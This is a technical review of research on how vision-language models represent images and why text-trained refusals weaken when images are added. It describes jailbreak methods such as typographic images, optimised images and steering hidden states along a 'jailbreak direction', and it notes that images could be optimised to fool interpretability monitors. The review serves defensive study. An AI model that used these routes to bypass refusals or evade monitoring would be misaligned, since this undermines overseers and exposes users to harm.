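LatentLens can also show which layer's text states a visual token resembles most. In most of the models, visual tokens at the input were closer to text from the middle of the network than to text at the input. With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the nearest matches for visual tokens at layer 0 came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text at layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six finished models showed it.

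Patch vectors change little from layer to layer in the backbone, probably because the vision encoder has already added context from the rest of the image. Word embeddings start without context. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, so the model needs several layers of attention to determine which meaning applies.

This would explain why the older methods recover so little. Word embeddings come from the beginning of the network and the logit lens uses the end, while the best matches are in between. A linear probe trained on text at an early layer may also fail on visual tokens at the same layer, because the two sets of hidden states may be at different stages of processing. A negative result could therefore mean only that the information is in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect.

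### The limits of a matching word

About a third of visual tokens cannot be interpreted even with LatentLens, and those that can are still mostly unexplained. In LLaMA3-8B with CLIP, the cosine similarities between visual tokens at layer 16 and their best matches cluster in two ranges, 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine near zero, so 0.4 is a real resemblance. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.4 accounts for only 0.4² = 16 percent of the squared length of the hidden state. The other 84 percent may contain position, texture, other objects or nothing useful.

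The readings also vary between models that should be equivalent. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one projector from a different random starting point, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. The replacements had similar meanings, so a reading is better evidence of a patch's general subject than of any exact word.

Readability also depends on the training task. In another version of the model, trained to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". A visual token can presumably carry the information a task requires without resembling a useful word.

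For safety work, the choice of images is a bigger gap. The study used ordinary captioned images and did not test harmful scenes or optimised pixel changes. Its stored descriptions also came from everyday scenes. LatentLens can't return a concept that is missing from those descriptions, and Krojer and colleagues warn that results may be poorer for specialised subjects. Someone who optimises an image against a model could in principle also optimise it to keep the LatentLens reading harmless, so a normal reading would be weak evidence that the image had not been tampered with. In one example with printed text, LatentLens did return the exact words in the image, which is encouraging for the typographic images described earlier.

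Most importantly, Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

### Present in the model, missing from the answer

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined this last problem with simple questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" If a model answers "green" about a red light, either its visual tokens never contained the colour or the model failed to use it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

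They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs with labelled objects, asking about colour, material and shape. Their probe applies the logit lens to each visual token in the object's region and measures what fraction of the competing answers rank below the correct one, rather than reading off the top word. If "red" outranks 8 of the 10 other colours at a token, that token scores 0.8. The probe averages the scores over the region at every layer and feeds the averages to a small classifier that predicts whether the evidence is present. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object.

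By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. A probe can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object, strong enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and ran the probe again on the same errors. If *M* = 1 means that the probe finds the evidence, and *M*₋ is its result after the noise, then the true share μ satisfies

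$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_- = 0 \mid \text{error})}.$$

For LLaVA, the probe failed to find the evidence in 15.6 percent of errors. The published bound of 77.5 percent implies that this share rose to about 69 percent after the noise (1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775). The bound for Qwen was 61.0 percent.

These bounds assume that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe reports its absence at least as often as it does after the noise. That assumption is open to doubt because noise damages all the information about an object, including what kind of object it is. If a model's visual tokens identify a banana but hold nothing about its colour, the probe might still predict "yellow" because bananas usually are, and so report evidence that isn't there. If this happens often, the true share could be below the bound.

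Veikherman and colleagues found more direct support by increasing attention from the text tokens to the object's region. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12 percent of the others, but it also made 4.74 percent of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate in the first group suggests that the probe picks up information the model can use, although about three quarters of these supposedly recoverable errors remained. The method also requires knowing the object's location in advance, so it can't serve as a general repair.

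The probe's success also suggests that tokens may hold plenty of information even when they look unreadable in a top-five logit lens test. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that maps made with the logit lens often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Yet on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking probe separated correct colours from incorrect ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A correct word can be far down a list of many thousands and still rank above the incorrect alternatives.

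Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the poor maps to image information moving from the visual tokens into the text tokens. Attention copies information without deleting it, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also point out that ordinary training scores a model only on the text it produces, so it doesn't directly reward keeping each visual token close to a word for its own patch. When they added a training term that did, the maps became much sharper and the model answered questions about images as accurately as before. Developers could evidently make visual tokens easier to read.

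Even a perfect reading of the visual tokens would leave out part of the computation. In most current VLMs, the image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier positions, so the visual tokens cannot contain anything about the question, as Veikherman and colleagues note. Any information that combines the picture and the request must appear at later positions. A similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses could let it register a hazard without acting on it, but tests with colours and shapes don't show whether this happens.

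### Learning a dictionary from the model itself

All the methods so far look for words. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in the hidden states first and leaves the naming until later. It is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state **x** from a large set of learned directions **d**ᵢ, called features, while using as few of them as possible:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i).$$

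Here *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

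In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The dictionaries' training data was all text, but many features also responded to images. For example, one feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Because the dictionaries weren't trained to connect text with images, this is strong evidence that the model shares some concepts across the two.

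The dictionaries were incomplete, however. Their reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception and dangerous content, and changing such features changed the model's output. Because a model can represent lies without telling them, they caution against reading much into the existence of a feature.

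Feature names can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, argues that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security. According to the critique, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. An auditor could make the same mistake by treating weak activity in a "weapon" feature as evidence of a weapon.

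Later work at Anthropic traced individual concepts across text and drawings. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responded to eyes in prose in several languages, in faces typed with keyboard characters, and in SVG files, which describe drawings in code. An @ sign activated the feature only after earlier lines had outlined a face. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model, turning down a "say smile" feature made the model draw a frown.

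Tarng and colleagues present these results as preliminary. All the drawings reached the models as text, so the results provide no evidence about images given as pixels. They do show that the absence of a feature is unreliable evidence. In one hand-drawn dog, the nose activated no nose feature until the researchers moved its line of code below the code for the eyes, which changed the order in which the model received the parts but not the drawing itself.

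There is less evidence from pixels in open VLMs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the most active features in LLaVA-1.5 for pictures and text about the same class of object. It reports overlap for most of the classes examined, but describes this part of the work as preliminary and qualitative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues changed features inside CLIP's vision encoder and found that LLaVA's answers changed accordingly, with no alteration to the language model. At least some of these features therefore carry information that the language model uses.

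Several teams have released dictionaries that outsiders can apply. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-4B, one of the VLMs in the attack study by Chen and colleagues. Its dictionaries were trained on text, so an auditor would first have to check how well the features reconstruct visual tokens. *Line of Sight* (2025) instead balances text and image tokens when training its autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, because the features that emerge depend heavily on the data.

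*SAE Checkpoints for Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* provides dictionaries for two newer models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The dictionaries were trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, so they may have no separate feature for a hazard that rarely appears in such scenes. An auditor would have to test a dictionary on known examples of that hazard before taking the lack of an active feature as a sign of safety.

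## Why does safety training on text not fully carry over to images?

Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation. The first, erosion, is that later training on images damages a language model's learned ability to refuse. The second, mismatch, is that this ability survives, but images produce hidden states unlike those of the text on which the model learned to refuse. If erosion is the main cause, a finished VLM should refuse less often than before even when it receives text alone, whereas if mismatch is the main cause, it should refuse about as well as before on text and fail mainly when an image is present.

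### Erosion during visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions about pictures. To test its effect on refusals, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three VLMs with the language models they were built on. They asked 40 questions about prohibited activities, both plainly and combined with four jailbreak prompts (texts written to talk a model out of refusing), and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Each VLM gave more harmful answers than its language model. LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers was about 6 percentage points higher than that of its language model, Vicuna 13B, on the plain questions and 27.5 points higher with jailbreak prompts.

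Six percentage points on 40 questions is only two or three answers, so the result with jailbreak prompts is stronger. A bigger problem is that the VLMs always received an image. The researchers used a blank white picture to imitate text-only input, but even a blank picture can weaken LLaVA's refusals. The comparison therefore changed both the weights and the input, so it can't separate the effects of erosion from those of mismatch.

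In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text prompts, without images, to each backbone and to the VLM made from it. The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

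| Model, given text alone | AdvBench, harmful | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 9.50 | 74.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.77 | 22.50 | 83.06 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 5.50 | 75.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.73 | 6.50 | 83.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | 3.00 | 68.40 |
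| MiniGPT-v2 (built on Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 19.04 | 16.50 | 88.80 |

Every VLM answered more harmful requests than its backbone, which is evidence that its safety training eroded. But the VLMs also answered more of the harmless questions, an improvement because refusing those was a mistake. Tuning seems to have made the models more willing to answer in general.

The rows for cleaned data test whether harmful examples in the training data caused the loss of safety. Zong and colleagues ran a content classifier over LLaVA's roughly 665,000 training examples and found 247 harmful ones, including sexual material, insults and jailbreak prompts. The classifier probably missed others. On the harmful XSTest questions, retraining without the 247 examples recovered 4 of the 17 points that the 7-billion-parameter model had lost, and 3.5 of the 4.5 points that the larger model had lost. There are only 200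 such questions, so 4 points is eight answers, and the exact proportions are uncertain.

The strongest evidence for erosion comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They filtered both the text and the images in LLaVA's training data for unsafe content, then used the rest to turn Llama-2-Chat 7B into a VLM. On text alone, its average attack success rate rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. The rate rose more on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, from 10.9 to 58.1 percent. On SorryBench, the other text benchmark, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent.

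Lee and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the model. Earlier work on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful requests. After image training, the hidden states in these safety layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with those of the original model. Later layers had changed even more, so the low similarity alone is weak evidence that changes to the safety layers reduced refusals. But freezing the safety layers' weights during image training preserved more of the model's refusals, while freezing layers 15 to 31 did not. Freezing the safety layers helped mostly on text and only modestly on images, so changes to these layers can't be the whole explanation.

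### Models that still refuse text

Other results show almost no erosion. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 harmful images and generated a caption for each. They asked models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption, and measured how often a model avoided a toxic response. For images of guns, the percentages were:

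| VLM | Backbone, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.46 | 51.94 | 1.95 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.45 | 39.27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.42 | 86.90 | 5.72 |

As mismatch predicts, no VLM fell more than 3 points below its backbone on captions across seven categories of image, but all of them almost always complied when given the image.

The task is a little odd because describing a picture of a cigarette or a glass of beer does no obvious harm. VLMs are also trained to describe pictures, so refusal is especially unlikely in the image condition. InstructBLIP's developers froze its language model and trained only the parts around it, so its results on captions could hardly have changed and are no evidence that tuning is harmless.

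Safety does erode, but how much depends on how difficult the test prompts are and on the backbone, which probably explains the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used plain captions, whereas most of the loss that Lee and colleagues found was on adversarial prompts. A model can keep refusing obvious cases after its margin of safety has shrunk. Llama-2-Chat also had unusually strict safety training, so it had more safety to lose, and in the comparison by Zong and colleagues, the VLM built on it showed the largest rise on AdvBench.

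### The modality gap

The mismatch explanation starts from the modality gap, which means that image and text representations occupy separate regions of the same space. Suppose text tokens cluster around (5, 5) and visual tokens around (−20, 3). A backbone that learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests near (5, 5) has not been trained to do so near (−20, 3), and may do it badly there.

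To measure the gap, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, compared the average and the spread of the two groups of tokens at every layer. Apart from rescaling and the removal of outliers, their measure is

$$\log \sum_{k} \Big( \lVert \mu_k^v - \mu_k^t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_k^v + \Sigma_k^t - 2(\Sigma_k^v \Sigma_k^t)^{1/2}\big) \Big),$$

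where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the visual (*v*) or text (*t*) tokens at layer *k*. The value is low when the two groups overlap. Across five VLMs, models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. That is weak evidence, because with five models a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The gap was already there after the first training stage, in which only the projector learns.

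Yang and colleagues then ran a better test by trying to reduce the gap. In an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, the distance between visual and text tokens was more than 30 times the distance between text tokens. While training the projector, the researchers added a penalty equal to the squared distance between a visual token and a text token, averaged over every such pair in an example.

The visual tokens moved much closer to text, but the average rate of unsafe answers fell only from 50.4 to 44.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the original text-only backbone. The rate fell by 16.3 points on harmful requests with related photographs, but barely changed (59.0 to 58.8 percent) on FigStep, a benchmark of harmful requests shown as written text in images. Two other models improved more, including MiniGPT-4, whose rate on the photograph and optimised-image tests fell from 54.4 to 30.1 percent.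 The gap between visual and text tokens contributes to unsafe answers, but narrowing it on average doesn't ensure that a harmful image is represented near the words for the same harm.

### Moving the hidden state back

A second line of work studies the image-induced shift, which is the change in the final token's hidden state when an image is added to a request but the text stays the same. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) plotted final-token states from three VLMs and found that requests with images formed a separate group from requests without them. Blank pictures and random noise had the same effect as photographs.

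Their method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), tries to cancel the shift while the model runs. It needs three hidden states for the same request: **h**ₒ with the original image, **h**_c with a meaningless image, and **h**ₜ with text alone. The corrected state is

$$\mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{h}_o + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c),$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. If **h**ₜ = (5, 5), **h**_c = (3, 1) and **h**ₒ = (4, 2), then the correction at full strength is (2, 4) and the new state is (6, 6). This equals the text-only state plus (1, 1), the part that the photograph contributed beyond what any picture would. CMRM can compute the correction separately for each request or estimate one direction from a whole dataset.

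VLSafe pairs 1,110 harmful text requests with harmless images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53 percent of the requests with their images, and CMRM reduced this to as low as 3.15 percent. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points. CMRM changed no weights, so the model must still have had the ability to refuse the harmful requests.

However, the choice of test favoured CMRM, because in VLSafe all the harm is in the text and the image is irrelevant. If the image is blank, **h**ₒ = **h**_c, and the correction at full strength restores the text-only state, in which the model already refuses. CMRM therefore shows that the shift can suppress refusals of harmful text, but it is weaker evidence about harm that only the image conveys. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on a wider set of attacks. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 50.4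 to 45.2 percent, and the rate on FigStep rose slightly. A later comparison was also unfavourable to CMRM.

### Images and captions in the layers that trigger refusal

Harm in the image itself is the case that Xu and colleagues studied. They first located the layers where a model begins to refuse harmful text. At each layer *j*, they applied the logit lens to the final token and calculated how much each word's probability had gained since the previous layer:

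$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}.$$

If "sorry" has a probability of 0.01 at one layer and 0.20 at the next, its score is log 20, or about 3.0. The researchers say the safety mechanism activates at the first layer where an apology word scores higher than any other word. The final token's attention to the harmful words in the text peaked in the same layers. Hiding these words from the model in those layers reduced refusals more than hiding them in other layers. However, the prompt told the models to apologise if the input was toxic, so the layers may partly reflect obedience to that instruction.

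They then averaged the hidden states of each image and of its caption and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the activation layers, it was well below the similarity that CLIP gave the same pairs. This comparison is not very meaningful, because cosines from two different spaces have no common scale. Comparing both inputs at the same layer may also understate their resemblance, since Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens often match text from a different layer.

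An intervention by Xu and colleagues gives better support for the mismatch explanation. They added the average hidden state of the caption to every visual token, and the models avoided toxic responses more often, especially when they added it in the activation layers. But this also gave the models information from the caption's harmful words. A control that added an equally large vector from a harmless caption would help rule out the possibility that any change of that size has the same effect.

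Training the image states to resemble caption states also partly worked. Xu and colleagues trained a model this way, with no images labelled for safety, and it avoided toxic responses to 30.83 percent of gun images. LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same backbone, did so for only 1.95 percent, while the backbone itself reached 52.46 percent on captions. The new model also received a related text with each image, which may explain some of the gain.

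*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) builds an "unsafe" region from keywords in six risk categories and measures how closely visual tokens align with it at each layer. The visual tokens were consistently less aligned with this region in successful attacks than in attacks the model refused. This is a correlation, and an image that depicts its subject vaguely could lower both the alignment and the chance of refusal.

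### Discrete words and continuous vectors

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) offer another version of the mismatch explanation in *ETA*. They argue that safety training on text exposes a model only to a fixed set of word embeddings, while a projector can output any vector, including ones far from every word. To test this, they replaced each visual token with the word embedding that had the highest cosine similarity to it.

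The rate of unsafe answers fell in all four VLMs. On the harmful requests in SPA-VL, a dataset of images and questions, it fell from 46.04 to 39.25 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 40.75 to 24.91 percent for the 13B version. On 100 requests from VLSafe, the 7B model's rate fell from 78 to 40 percent.

The SPA-VL result is ambiguous because the replacement turns a picture into a jumble of repeated words and fragments. The jumble may contain a harmful word that triggers a refusal, or it may leave the model unable to give a useful answer. VLSafe is a cleaner test because its images are harmless and its requests make sense without them. The share of unsafe answers fell by 38 points there, which suggests that the unusual vectors themselves had been weakening refusals. But 40 percent of the answers were still unsafe, even with an input made up entirely of ordinary word embeddings. In the CMRM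 study, which used a different judge, the same model gave unsafe answers to only 1.91 percent of VLSafe requests without an image. The continuous nature of image vectors therefore can't be the only problem, and a long string of meaningless words may also disrupt refusals.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of visual tokens being continuous from the effect of their distance from word embeddings. A continuous vector can lie very close to a word embedding, and a model might treat it just like that word. To test continuity on its own, researchers would need to move visual tokens different distances from their nearest words and measure refusals at each distance.

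### Telling erosion and mismatch apart

An auditor can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Comparing a backbone with its VLM on text alone tests for erosion. Running the same VLM with and without an image holds the weights constant, so any difference must come from the input. Replacing an image with its caption keeps much of the content and changes its form. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these comparisons gave the following percentages of unsafe or compliant answers:

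| Comparison | Requests | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, then VLM, both on text alone | AdvBench | 3.28 | 6.45 | Zong and colleagues |
| Text alone, then with a blank image | VLSafe | 1.91 | 56.87 | Liu, Shang and colleagues |
| Caption, then image | VLSafe | 5.52 | 61.53 | Liu, Shang and colleagues |

The requests and judges differ, so the rows can't be added up, but on plain harmful requests, adding an image had a far larger effect than tuning. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found an effect in the same direction, with a blank image raising the same model's attack success rate from 15 to 34 percent on 100 harmful instructions. Its plot of the hidden states also shows harmful and harmless requests well separated without an image and much less so with one.

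When adding an image weakens a model's refusals, the cause may be visual instruction tuning rather than the modality gap. None of LLaVA's image examples was meant to teach refusal, so this tuning might teach a model that requests with pictures always get an answer. Comparing responses with and without an image would not distinguish this form of erosion from mismatch, because the erosion would appear only when an image is present.

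In the tests by Xu and colleagues, InstructBLIP avoided toxic responses to 39.27 percent of the gun captions but only 0.75 percent of the gun images. Changes to the language model's weights can't explain this difference, because those weights were frozen. However, the trained connecting module could have learned to produce vectors that encourage an answer, so even this case does not isolate distance from text as the cause.

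Attempts at repair also suggest that text and image failures are separate problems, because safety training on text alone reduces the success of text attacks far more than that of image attacks. When Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B this kind of training, its attack success rate fell from 6.45 percent to zero on the text prompts of AdvBench, but only from 90.4 to 87.0 percent on the image prompts of FigStep. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with preference training on another model, Tulu-2-VL. Text-only safety data reduced its average attack success rate from 64.7 to 40.9 percent on text, but only from 95.4 to 90.8 percent on images.

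Erosion and mismatch can occur in the same model. Tuning may weaken the model's response to all harmful requests, and an image may then move the hidden state into a region where that weakened response is least reliable.

### Safety data with images

The most direct remedy is to include images in safety training. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and suitable answers. Some images are harmful, and each harmless one comes with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples reduced its attack success rate on FigStep from 90.4 percent to zero. On VLGuard's harmful test images, the rate fell from 72.62 to 0.23 percent. The model still learned to refuse harmful images in the privacy category when that category was left out of the training data.

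The model still answered 80.8 percent of the harmless XSTest questions when its training included the ordinary examples, but only 41.6 percent when it was trained on VLGuard alone.

Lee and colleagues had more trouble with the same data. When they mixed VLGuard into the image training of Llama-2-Chat, the attack success rate was 3.1 percent on images but stayed at 44.8 percent on text. Applying VLGuard after the image training brought both rates down to 0.7 percent, but the model then refused 73.2 percent of harmless XSTest questions and almost completely failed one of three tests of visual ability. Averaging its weights with those of a more capable model, in a 4 to 6 ratio, gave a better balance. Zong and colleagues saw less of the damage to text refusals, probably because they tested text mainly with plain requests and one simple attack.

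More recent work shows that safety training on text can sometimes carry over to images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers and towards refusals while preserving its other behaviour. After unlearning from text alone, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with harmful visual inputs succeeded only 0.4 percent of the time. But writing the same requests in images recovered up to 58 to 69 percent of the suppressed behaviour across three models. This is surprising because Li and colleagues found that newer models refuse requests written in images more reliably than scenes. The three models date from 2023, so the result is better evidence about the method than about current products.

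### Natively multimodal training

Natively multimodal models did not consistently refuse more harmful scenes than other models in August 2026 tests by Li and colleagues. Native training might be expected to prevent both problems, since there is no finished text model for image training to erode and the network can already use images when it learns to refuse. Yet of the models Li and colleagues class as native, Gemma-4-31B refused most harmful scenes and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused few. Qwen3-VL-8B, which they don't count as native, did about as well as Gemma.

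An adapted model can therefore match a native one. Li and colleagues also examined whether text and images engage the same safety neurons in native models. The tested models differ in size, developer and safety data as well as in the order of training, so we can't tell from the refusal rates which of these made the difference. A fair test would give identical safety training to an adapted and a native model of the same size, once with text alone and once with images included.

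## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

An image can shift the final token's hidden state so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The shift might make the model represent the request as harmless, or the model might still represent the harm but fail to refuse. The two failures need different fixes, and an auditor who monitors hidden states can't detect harm that those states don't represent.

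The wording of an answer gives some evidence. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) has an AI judge assess each answer twice, once for awareness of the specific hazard and once for whether the model withheld the help requested. This gives four outcomes:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Showed awareness of the hazard | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| Showed no awareness | blind refusal | deflection |

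An answer is informed compliance if it explains how to mix two cleaning products and then warns of poisonous fumes, and a deflection if it treats the request as an ordinary question about cleaning. The judge sees only the answer's text, so a model that recognises a hazard without mentioning it is counted as having missed it. Researchers have therefore also looked for recognition in the model's hidden states, but they disagree about what they found.

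### Images that make requests look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that images make harmful requests look safer to the model. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. In the harmful requests, the text was innocuous and the image conveyed the harm through a generated picture, printed words or both. For a text-only comparison, they replaced each image with a caption written by the VLM.

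They then trained linear probes on the final token's hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on the caption versions separated harmful from harmless requests with about 90 percent accuracy. With images, accuracy was about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. A text-trained probe applied to the image versions classified about 95 percent of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70 percent of the harmful ones.

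The test set came from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, so these percentages are rough. A probe trained on so few requests could also miss information that the hidden states contain. But the text probes had equally little training data and did much better, so the harm was at least harder for a probe to detect when it came from an image.

Next, Zou and colleagues computed a safety direction **s**, the average hidden state of the harmless text requests minus that of the harmful ones. They compared it with the average change in hidden state from the caption version to the image version. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved the hidden states of harmful requests in the direction of **s**.

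Their repair, ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration), removes only the part of the change that lies along the safety direction. With **ŝ** as the safety direction scaled to length one, the corrected state is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \big[(\mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{caption}})\cdot \hat{\mathbf{s}}\big]\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}.$$

If the image version has a projection of 4 on the safety direction and the caption version has −1, ShiftDC subtracts 5 units along that direction. It leaves everything at right angles unchanged, which should preserve most of the visual detail.

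On LLaVA-1.5-7B with combined images, ShiftDC reduced the average attack success rate from 53.3 to 10.3 percent across the eight MM-SafetyBench categories with clearly harmful content. Across all 13 categories, the rate fell less, from 70.5 to 43.6 percent, because it stayed above 90 percent in the other five, which include legal and financial advice. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, hardly changed.

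Zou and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was harmful. After the repair, the models' accuracy with images rose to about the same level as with text, while the share of harmless requests they called harmful rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that the safety direction affects a model's judgement of harm as well as its tendency to refuse.

The caption complicates this conclusion, because the improvement is compatible with either diagnosis. The formula gives the corrected state exactly the same projection on **ŝ** as the caption version, so ShiftDC takes this value from a run in which the model read a written description of the image. The caption could have revealed harm that the model had missed in the image, or the imported value could have restored the refusal in a model that had recognised the harm but failed to act on it.

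### Harm the model recognises but answers

Wei and colleagues object to this kind of data because it changes the wording along with the image and relies on pictures to convey abstract harms. A low probe score might result from an ambiguous request rather than from images interfering with recognition.

Wei and colleagues studied requests whose text states the harm openly, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. They sorted the final token's hidden states into three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's layer 19, one axis separated harmless from harmful requests and the other separated refusals from harmful answers. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. They conclude that the image moves a harmful request into a distinct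 state in which the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

They define a jailbreak direction, which runs from the average refused request to the average answered one, with both groups made up of harmful requests:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} \rVert}.$$

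The image-induced shift is Δ**h** = **h**_image − **h**_text, where **h**_text comes from the same text without an image. The amount of the shift along the jailbreak direction, and its share of the total, are

$$s = \Delta\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d}, \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{s}{\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} \rVert}.$$

Their repair, JRS-Rem, removes this component when its share is above 0.2:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - s\,\mathbf{d} \quad \text{if } \tilde{s} > 0.2.$$

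Suppose a picture shifts the hidden state by 10 units, with a component of 3.5 units along the jailbreak direction. The share is 0.35, which is above the threshold, so JRS-Rem subtracts that component. The remaining shift is √(100 − 12.25), or about 9.4 units, so most of the picture's effect remains. A harmless request with a share of 0.08 would be below the threshold, so JRS-Rem would leave it unchanged. Wei and colleagues report that the share tended to exceed 0.3 for harmful answers and stay below 0.1 for harmless requests.

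Removing or adding the jailbreak direction affects whether LLaVA refuses. On HADES requests with combined images (a generated picture plus printed keywords), removing half of the component along this direction reduced the attack success rate from 84.9 to 46.2 percent, and removing all of it reduced the rate to 12.4 percent. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rate at 84.2 percent. When the jailbreak direction was added to requests that LLaVA had refused, the model gave harmful answers to between 67.7 and 80.1 percent of them, depending on the strength of the addition. Adding random directions produced harmful answers to at most 1.6 percent.

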